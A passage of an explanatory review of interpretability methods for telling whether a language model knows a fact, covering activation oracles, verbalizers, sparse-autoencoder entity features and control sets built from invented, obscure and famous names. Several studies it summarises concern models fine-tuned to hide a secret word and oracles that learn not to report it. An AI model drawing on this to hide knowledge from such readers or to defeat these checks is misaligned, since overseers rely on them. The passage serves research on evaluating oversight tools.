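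The developers reasonably suggest that the scores are low because the knowledge may not be firmly present in the activations. Their targets' accuracy dropped to about 55%, barely above chance, when they were asked about the same facts in yes-or-no questions. The oracles for Llama and Qwen did better on these questions than the targets themselves, which would be hard to explain if the oracles were only repeating what asking the targets directly already reveals.

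The other argument for using an oracle is convenience. Training the one for Qwen3-8B took ten hours on one processor, and anyone can then ask it new questions without building a tool for each. An oracle that is right one time in five can still be useful to an investigator who checks every lead, but it causes problems when someone treats unchecked leads as findings.

In one anecdote, Qwen3-8B wrote a description of the film *Her* with 14 details, three of them wrong. Karvonen and colleagues asked the oracle whether the model was confident about each detail. The oracle flagged three as uncertain, and two of those were wrong. Asking Qwen follow-up questions worked about as well, and Karvonen and colleagues did not pursue the idea.

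### Guesses that come without a warning

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrong and are not trained to express uncertainty. On a known-unknown control, such an oracle would give some answer to almost every question.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to reduce invented details and vague answers. They suspected that the old training questions encouraged guessing, because the activations often didn't contain the answer. They instead had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that the activations from the first part could plausibly answer. They also gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers and added them at greater strength.

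The new questions made the answers more specific, and the judges at first counted more invented details, because errors are harder to detect in vague statements. A vague answer, like a refusal, can therefore appear accurate. Excluding the step that introduced these questions, the oracles' score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, but Bauer and colleagues say that their oracles still hallucinate frequently.

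A habit of answering "No" can mislead in a similar way. On one yes-or-no task, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, as expected by chance, even though the gap between its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" separated the two groups well (AUC 0.83). If the question were "Does the model know this person's birthplace?", that oracle might say "No" for every person and pass the control perfectly. Scoring the probabilities and using the control to set a threshold would recover the information.

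Another remedy is to ask several times and keep only the answers that recur. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers per question and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the questions passed the filter. At these rates, out of 1,000 questions, the filter would keep 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, and discard about 283 right ones.

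Agreement among an oracle's sampled answers can be a much better guide to whether it is right than the confidence it states. Torrielli and colleagues asked an oracle twice about a copy of Qwen3.6-27B that was hiding the word "blue". The oracle was right once and wrong once, and stated 100% confidence both times. Agreement across 20 sampled answers was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. If the investigator can list the possible words, having the oracle score each one works even better, and this more than doubled accuracy for one oracle.

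All these targets had a secret word, so the figures measure how well confidence separates right words from wrong ones, not whether there is a word to find. This matters when most of the models under investigation have no secret. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a secret word, the agreement filter keeps an answer for 19.4% of them, and 94.3% of those answers are right. Suppose the filter also keeps an answer for 5% (a made-up figure) of the 900 models with no secret. Then 18 of the 64 reports are correct, or 28%. To measure how often the filter really keeps an answer for models with no secret, an experimenter has to run the oracle on such models with the same prompts and filter. This test matters more when 20 candidate words are listed, because one of them always ranks first.

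### Oracles that learn not to report

Training an oracle on activations from the model it will examine can make it less accurate, even though this seems like an obvious way to improve it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) tested this with copies of Qwen3-8B that were hiding one of five words. On the copies trained only to give hints about a word, the original oracle named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy with the same secret only 35%.

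Bersia and Gaintseva could still detect the word inside the oracle with a simple probe, even though the oracle failed to output it. The oracle had become worse at reporting the one concept present throughout its training.

Such an oracle could score very well on a known-unknown control, since it would rarely name the word for a model that had never learned it. But its failure to name the word would not show whether a model had learned it. The matched known set would reveal this fault only if it included that word. A general set of known facts might not, because these oracles could still name other words much of the time.

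### Words that appear whatever the model learned

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (October 2026) includes the kind of check that the secret-word tests need. A natural language autoencoder consists of a verbalizer that describes an activation and a second model that tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The two train together, and a description is good if it allows a close reconstruction. This training doesn't require written questions and answers, so the verbalizer can't learn flawed patterns from them, though it can still develop flawed patterns of its own.

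The paper subtracts the original model's activations from those of a copy hiding a secret word, and has the verbalizer describe the difference. For each copy, it counts mentions of that copy's word and of the other 19. Most words appeared mainly in descriptions for the copies hiding them. The main exception was "book", which had a 40% rate of false mentions for Qwen2.5-7B.

Each description in this count consists of four samples, and a mention in any of them counts. A single sample would mention "book" about 12% of the time if the samples were independent, and more often if they tend to repeat each other. Suppose an investigator has one description of each of the 20 copies, and the verbalizer always mentions "book" when it is the secret. A test on the "book" copy alone would then give a perfect score. But about 7.6 of the other 19 descriptions will also mention "book", so a mention identifies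 the right copy only 12% of the time.

The paper recommends comparing each description with those of other fine-tuned models before drawing conclusions from it. This comparison doesn't require knowing why the verbalizer favours a word, and it needs no new training if the other models already exist.

The same comparison can show whether an attempt to improve the verbalizer has worked. The paper trained the Qwen verbalizer further on six copies whose secret words included "book" and "song", rewarding it for naming the secret word. It then tested the verbalizer on seven copies with other secret words. Mentions of the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% of descriptions, while mentions of a wrong one mostly stayed below 2%. If the verbalizer had only learned to produce common nouns more often, both figures should have risen.

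Before retraining, the verbalizer named "leaf" in about 5% of the descriptions of every test copy. Retraining removed that tendency, but "snow" then appeared in as many as 12.6% of the descriptions of a copy trained on a different word. With a smaller reward, nearly every description mentioned secrets, hints or guessing games, apparently whatever the input. Because all those copies had a hidden word, counting such mentions as successes would have made this verbalizer look nearly perfect. Only a model without one could have exposed the error.

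## Telling ignorance apart from unfamiliarity

The three-way truth probe may have passed its control only by detecting names that were not in the model's training data. The same could be true of any method that makes no false knowledge reports about invented people. In practice, this could mislead an investigator who asks where a famous footballer married last month, after the model's training cutoff. A method that detects only unfamiliar names will wrongly report that the model knows the answer, because the footballer's name is familiar.

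### Features that respond to known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for parts of a model's activations that depend on whether the model knows a named entity. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had two Gemma 2 models supply facts about each, such as a player's birthplace. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest.

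They then took the activations at the last token of each name and broke them down with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

activations ≈ (weight 1 × direction 1) + (weight 2 × direction 2) + … + constant

Most of the weights are zero for any given token. Each direction in the dictionary corresponds to a feature, which is active when its weight is above zero. To find a feature for unknown names, Ferrando and colleagues scored each one by

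separation = (share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active)

A feature active on 80% of unknown players and 10% of known ones would score 0.7. They scored each feature on four kinds of entity, including players, films and songs, and chose the one with the highest minimum score, so that it had to work for all four. They found a "known" feature by reversing the subtraction. In Gemma 2 2B, the "known" feature responds to Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*, and the "unknown" feature responds to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

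When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature by adding its direction to the activations, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It had originally said that Leo Barnhorst, a player it knew nothing about, was born in Berlin. After moderate strengthening, it replied that it had no access to such information. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent an answer about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The "unknown" feature seems to work partly by reducing attention to the entity's name in later layers, where the model normally retrieves facts about the entity. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and strengthening Llama's "known" feature did not reduce its refusals.

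These features therefore help determine whether a model answers. But they respond to names, and each name had a single label for all its facts. A model may know where a player was born without knowing which teams he played for, and a feature that sorted every name correctly could still contain no information about which of those facts the model knows.

### The check on later songs

The "unknown" names were real things about which the model had given wrong answers, and wrong answers are weak evidence of ignorance. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also tried the features on 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, which they put at August 2024. The last column follows from the other two:

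| | "Unknown" feature active | "Known" feature active | Neither active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% | at least 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% | at least 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% | at least 10.6% |

The features tend to activate as expected in all three models, but they would make poor detectors of ignorance. Treating an inactive "unknown" feature as a sign of knowledge would give a false report rate of 47% for Gemma 2 2B and 24% for Llama. Counting only an active "known" feature works better, but the rate is still 22% for Gemma 2 9B.

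Some of these errors may come from the titles. New songs often share a title with an older song or use a common phrase, so the model can recognise the words without having any information about the song. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some of the titles may have been in the training data. Even a perfect result would not have separated ignorance from unfamiliarity, because most new songs have unfamiliar names as well as unknown facts.

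### Whether the features only track predictable words

A simpler possible explanation is that the features respond only to how predictable the words of a name are. For example, a model can easily predict "Submarine" after "the Beatles song Yellow", but not after "the Beatles song Turquoise".

Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text by comparing each feature's activity with the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.067 for the "known" feature and zero for the "unknown" one, which they call negligible.

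This is convincing for the "unknown" feature but less so for the "known" one, which is active on only 0.6% of tokens. Because the feature is so rare, its correlation with predictability across a whole text would be no more than about 0.08 even if the tokens where it is active were a full standard deviation more predictable than the rest. A correlation of 0.067 is therefore compatible with a large difference in predictability.

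Ruling out predictable words would still leave fame as a possible explanation. Models usually know more about things that appear often in their training data, so a feature that measured only how often a name appeared would separate known from unknown entities quite well.

### Famous, obscure and invented names

Comparing invented names with real but obscure ones helps to separate the effects of strange spelling from those of lack of fame. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four Polish language models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters "Who is X?" about 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes, and repeated the design for cities, writers and musicians.

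Brzezinka measured how concentrated the activations were in a few of a layer's neurons just before the model answered:

share of neuron i = (its activation)² ÷ (sum of all squared activations)

concentration = sum of the squared shares

Four equally active neurons give 4 × (1/4)², or 0.25, while a single active neuron gives 1. The study also used a related entropy measure and reported the better of the two at its best layer. For athletes, the AUCs across the four models were:

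| Comparison | AUC |
|---|---|
| Famous and invented | 0.95–0.98 |
| Famous and obscure | 0.97–1.00 |
| Obscure and invented | 0.70–0.82 |

Choosing the best layer and measure can produce an AUC of about 0.7 even when the labels are shuffled, so the lowest figure in the last row may be due to chance. By this measure, an obscure real athlete looks much more like an invented one than like the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Strange spelling therefore can't be the main cause of the signal, which closely follows how famous the athlete is.

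Fame is a poor guide to what these models know. The smallest model separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUC of 0.95, but it answered correctly in all five attempts for none of the 42 famous athletes under strict marking and for six under lenient marking. The largest model did so for 19 under strict marking and 33 under lenient marking. A method that reported knowledge whenever the signal was strong would recognise the famous names but often credit the model with facts it didn't know. Within the famous group, neither the concentration measures nor a trained probe reliably separated athletes the model described correctly from those it got wrong. Only two of the models' 2,520 answers about athletes were refusals, so the replies didn't show when a model lacked knowledge either.

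### False answers built on strong associations

Famous names also allow errors of association, which invented names rarely do. For example, a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often appear together. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this an associated hallucination. It calls the error unassociated if the model knows nothing about a Brenda Johnston and guesses that she was born in Portland.

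To sort real errors into these groups, they blocked the model's attention to the name and measured how much its predictions changed. They counted a wrong answer as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, because this meant the answer depended heavily on the name. Llama 3 8B got 8,787 of 12,293 questions wrong, and 16% of its errors were associated.

They then measured how well several detectors told each kind of error from correct answers. The AUCs for Llama are:

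| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the end of the question | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Activations for the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views for the name | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views contain no information about the model's internal state, yet they separate unassociated errors from correct answers almost as well as the activations do. A good result on these errors is therefore weak evidence that a detector measures anything beyond how famous the subject is. All the detectors do badly on associated errors.

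Cheang and colleagues used attention to the name to define the groups, which guarantees some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers. But associated errors also behaved like correct answers when they disturbed the activations for the name or at the end of the question. They conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it learned, regardless of whether the result is true.

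Training a model to refuse had the same problem. After Llama learned to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of questions that had produced associated errors. That was slightly below the 29.5% refusal rate for questions it had previously answered correctly.

Associated errors are also more common for the names people are most likely to ask about. They made up 14% of Llama's answers for the most-viewed third of names and 1% for the least-viewed third. A control built from invented names misses almost all of these errors. An invented name may suggest a country, as Italian-sounding names do, but "Gravos Brixuna" has not appeared next to a particular city in the model's training data.

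Signals that depend on the question instead of the name may do somewhat better. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an earlier Gemma chat model that is active in ordinary text about undisclosed or undetermined things, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. Its activation just before the model replied separated correct answers from errors with an AUC of 0.73, well above chance but far from the near-perfect separation of famous from invented names.

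### Fictional names and the stability of beliefs

Fictional names, such as Sherlock Holmes, are another way to vary familiarity. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* compares fictional and invented names in 21 models. The experimenters showed each model 100 statements, then asked whether a further statement, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", was true, false or neither. The first 100 statements used names from either fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") or a name generator ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates").

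The study counts how many true statements a model accepted without this preamble but stopped accepting after it. For cities, the median across models was 27% after fictional statements, and 51% and 53% after two sets of invented ones. For word definitions, it was 34% after fictional statements, and 49% and 67% after the invented ones. The difference was smaller for medical statements. One set of invented names copied the letter patterns of the fictional names, so spelling is unlikely to explain the gap.

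Models therefore treat Bikini Bottom and Norminsk differently, although neither place exists. But the measure doesn't show whether a model recognises that it knows nothing about Norminsk. Reading 100 lines of apparent nonsense may make a model treat whatever follows as less credible, or may just make it more likely to choose "neither" regardless of the content.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, ask how firmly a model holds a single belief, without comparing invented and fictional names. They define the stability of a belief P as

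stability = (number of statements x for which Pr(P, given x) stays above a threshold) ÷ (number of all statements x)

where x ranges over the other statements that the model doesn't reject. For example, a model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which would make the belief about Oslo more fragile. Across 12 models and three subjects, less stable beliefs shifted more when a user repeatedly challenged them in 83.3% of the combinations, even after matching on the original probability.

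This might help with famous names, because a guess about a celebrity should be less stable than a fact the model learned. But the probabilities come from the three-way truth probe, which learned its "neither" class from invented names and rarely assigns real ones to it. Its estimates for unknown facts about familiar people therefore need their own control first.

### Obscure places and real names that sound invented

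*Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, from June 2026, tests real names that a method might mistake for invented ones. A probe on Gemma 2 2B separated the paper's plainly invented names from its real ones without error, although the model itself made up answers to about 70% of the questions with invented names. A further set of 115 questions is harder:

| Questions | Number | Refused | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
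| Obviously invented, such as the capital of Karvistan | 30 | 40% | – |
| Subtly invented, such as who signed the Treaty of Valmora | 30 | 13% | – |
| Well-known and real | 25 | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure and real, such as the capital of Nauru | 20 | 0% | 100% |
| Real but odd-sounding, such as the capital of Vanuatu | 10 | 0% | 60% |

The model refused 12 of the obvious inventions but only four of the subtle ones, so a control made only of obvious ones would have overstated how often it refuses. It attempted all ten questions about places like Vanuatu and got four wrong, so an odd name alone didn't make it refuse. With only ten questions, though, the true refusal rate for such names could be as high as about 26%.

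The model answered all 20 obscure questions correctly, so they are less useful as unknowns. It didn't refuse questions about unusual facts it knew, but this leaves untested how it responds when asked about real facts it doesn't know. The perfect separation also comes from the easier set of 100 questions, and the paper doesn't establish that the probe would do as well on the Treaty of Valmora.

### How far invented names can stand in for rare ones

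Supporters of invented names can reply that the names only need to predict behaviour on real things the model doesn't know. Jung and Gonen offer PhantomBench as a stand-in for rare real concepts on this basis. They found that abstention rates on invented items had a correlation of 0.755 with those on rare real items, against 0.322 with those on common ones, which supports this use. When models abstained, they also tended to express uncertainty or ask for context in similar proportions on invented and rare items. On common items, they more often accepted that the thing existed and said that it had no particular date or place.

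This is good evidence that invented names can reasonably replace rare names when an experimenter asks a model directly. But each point in the correlation averages many names. If some models are cautious about every unfamiliar name and others about none, the correlation will be strong even if nobody can predict which individual names a given model will decline.

The correlation also concerns the model's replies, whereas probes and verbalizers use its activations. In Brzezinka's study, a trained probe separated obscure athletes from invented ones with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.91. A method that reads activations may therefore give different results for the two groups even if the model's replies about them are similar.

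Most importantly, the rare items also had unfamiliar names, so the comparison includes no unknown facts about familiar things. Common items don't provide these, because models know many of the answers about them.

### A test set that separates the explanations

An experimenter can separate the explanations by varying how familiar the name is and whether the model knows the fact. Each column of the table below shows when a method that follows one simple rule would report knowledge.

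| Question | Detects ignorance | Reacts to strange spelling | Reacts to unfamiliar names | Reacts to whether the thing exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous name, fact the model knows | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Famous name, event after the cutoff | **No** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obscure real name, fact the model knows | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Obscure real name, fact the model doesn't know | **No** | Yes | No | Yes |
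| Invented name | **No** | No | No | No |
| Fictional name, fact from the story | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All four methods pass the test with invented names. Obscure names with ordinary spelling expose a method that reacts to strange spelling, and fictional names expose one that checks only whether the named thing exists. Among the unknown facts, only those about famous people expose a method that reacts to familiarity. Such a method also misses what the model does know about obscure things. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that systems that abstain when a name seems unfamiliar run this risk, because they decline more often on real but rarely mentioned things.

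An experimenter can find suitable obscure names by searching the target model's training text where it is public. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) does this to find real entities that are absent from a model's training text. The questions should ask for the same kind of fact in every row. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested 15 kinds of fact about made-up subjects and found that four models invented answers more readily for some kinds than others. If the famous names came with questions about birthplaces and the invented ones with questions about employers, the experimenter couldn't tell whether the names or the kinds of fact had affected the answers.

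The questions about famous people need the most care. Each should ask about an event after the cutoff that was unpredictable and did not replace an older fact. If an actor has changed agents since the cutoff, a method that reports the previous agent is describing real but outdated knowledge. "In which town did this actor buy a vineyard?" is better if the actor had never bought one before. Each question needs to be paired with one about a fact the model demonstrably knows about the same person, and both should leave out dates.

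An experimenter who can train the model can remove even the differences in wording by teaching one copy a new fact about a famous person and asking both that copy and an untaught one the same question. The fact could be invented and harmless, such as that Robert Lewandowski owns a bakery in a randomly drawn town. The untaught copy still associates Lewandowski with cities where he has played, so the test includes associations that could lead to a wrong guess, which invented names lack.

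For each method, the most informative figure is

(report rate on famous names with known facts) − (report rate on famous names with unlearnable facts)

When the known and unknown facts are all about familiar names, a method that only recognises names might report knowledge of 95% of each, so the difference is zero. If a method detects ignorance, the difference should be close to 100 percentage points, minus the percentage of known facts it misses.

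The rows also need separate scores, because a combined rate can hide a complete failure on one of them. Suppose a control has 280 invented names and 20 famous names paired with facts the model couldn't have learned, and a method makes no false reports on the first group but 19 on the second. Its overall false report rate is only 6.3%, even though it is wrong about nearly every famous person. An experimenter who can't improve such a method can still use it to check whether a model recognises a name, but not as evidence about particular facts.
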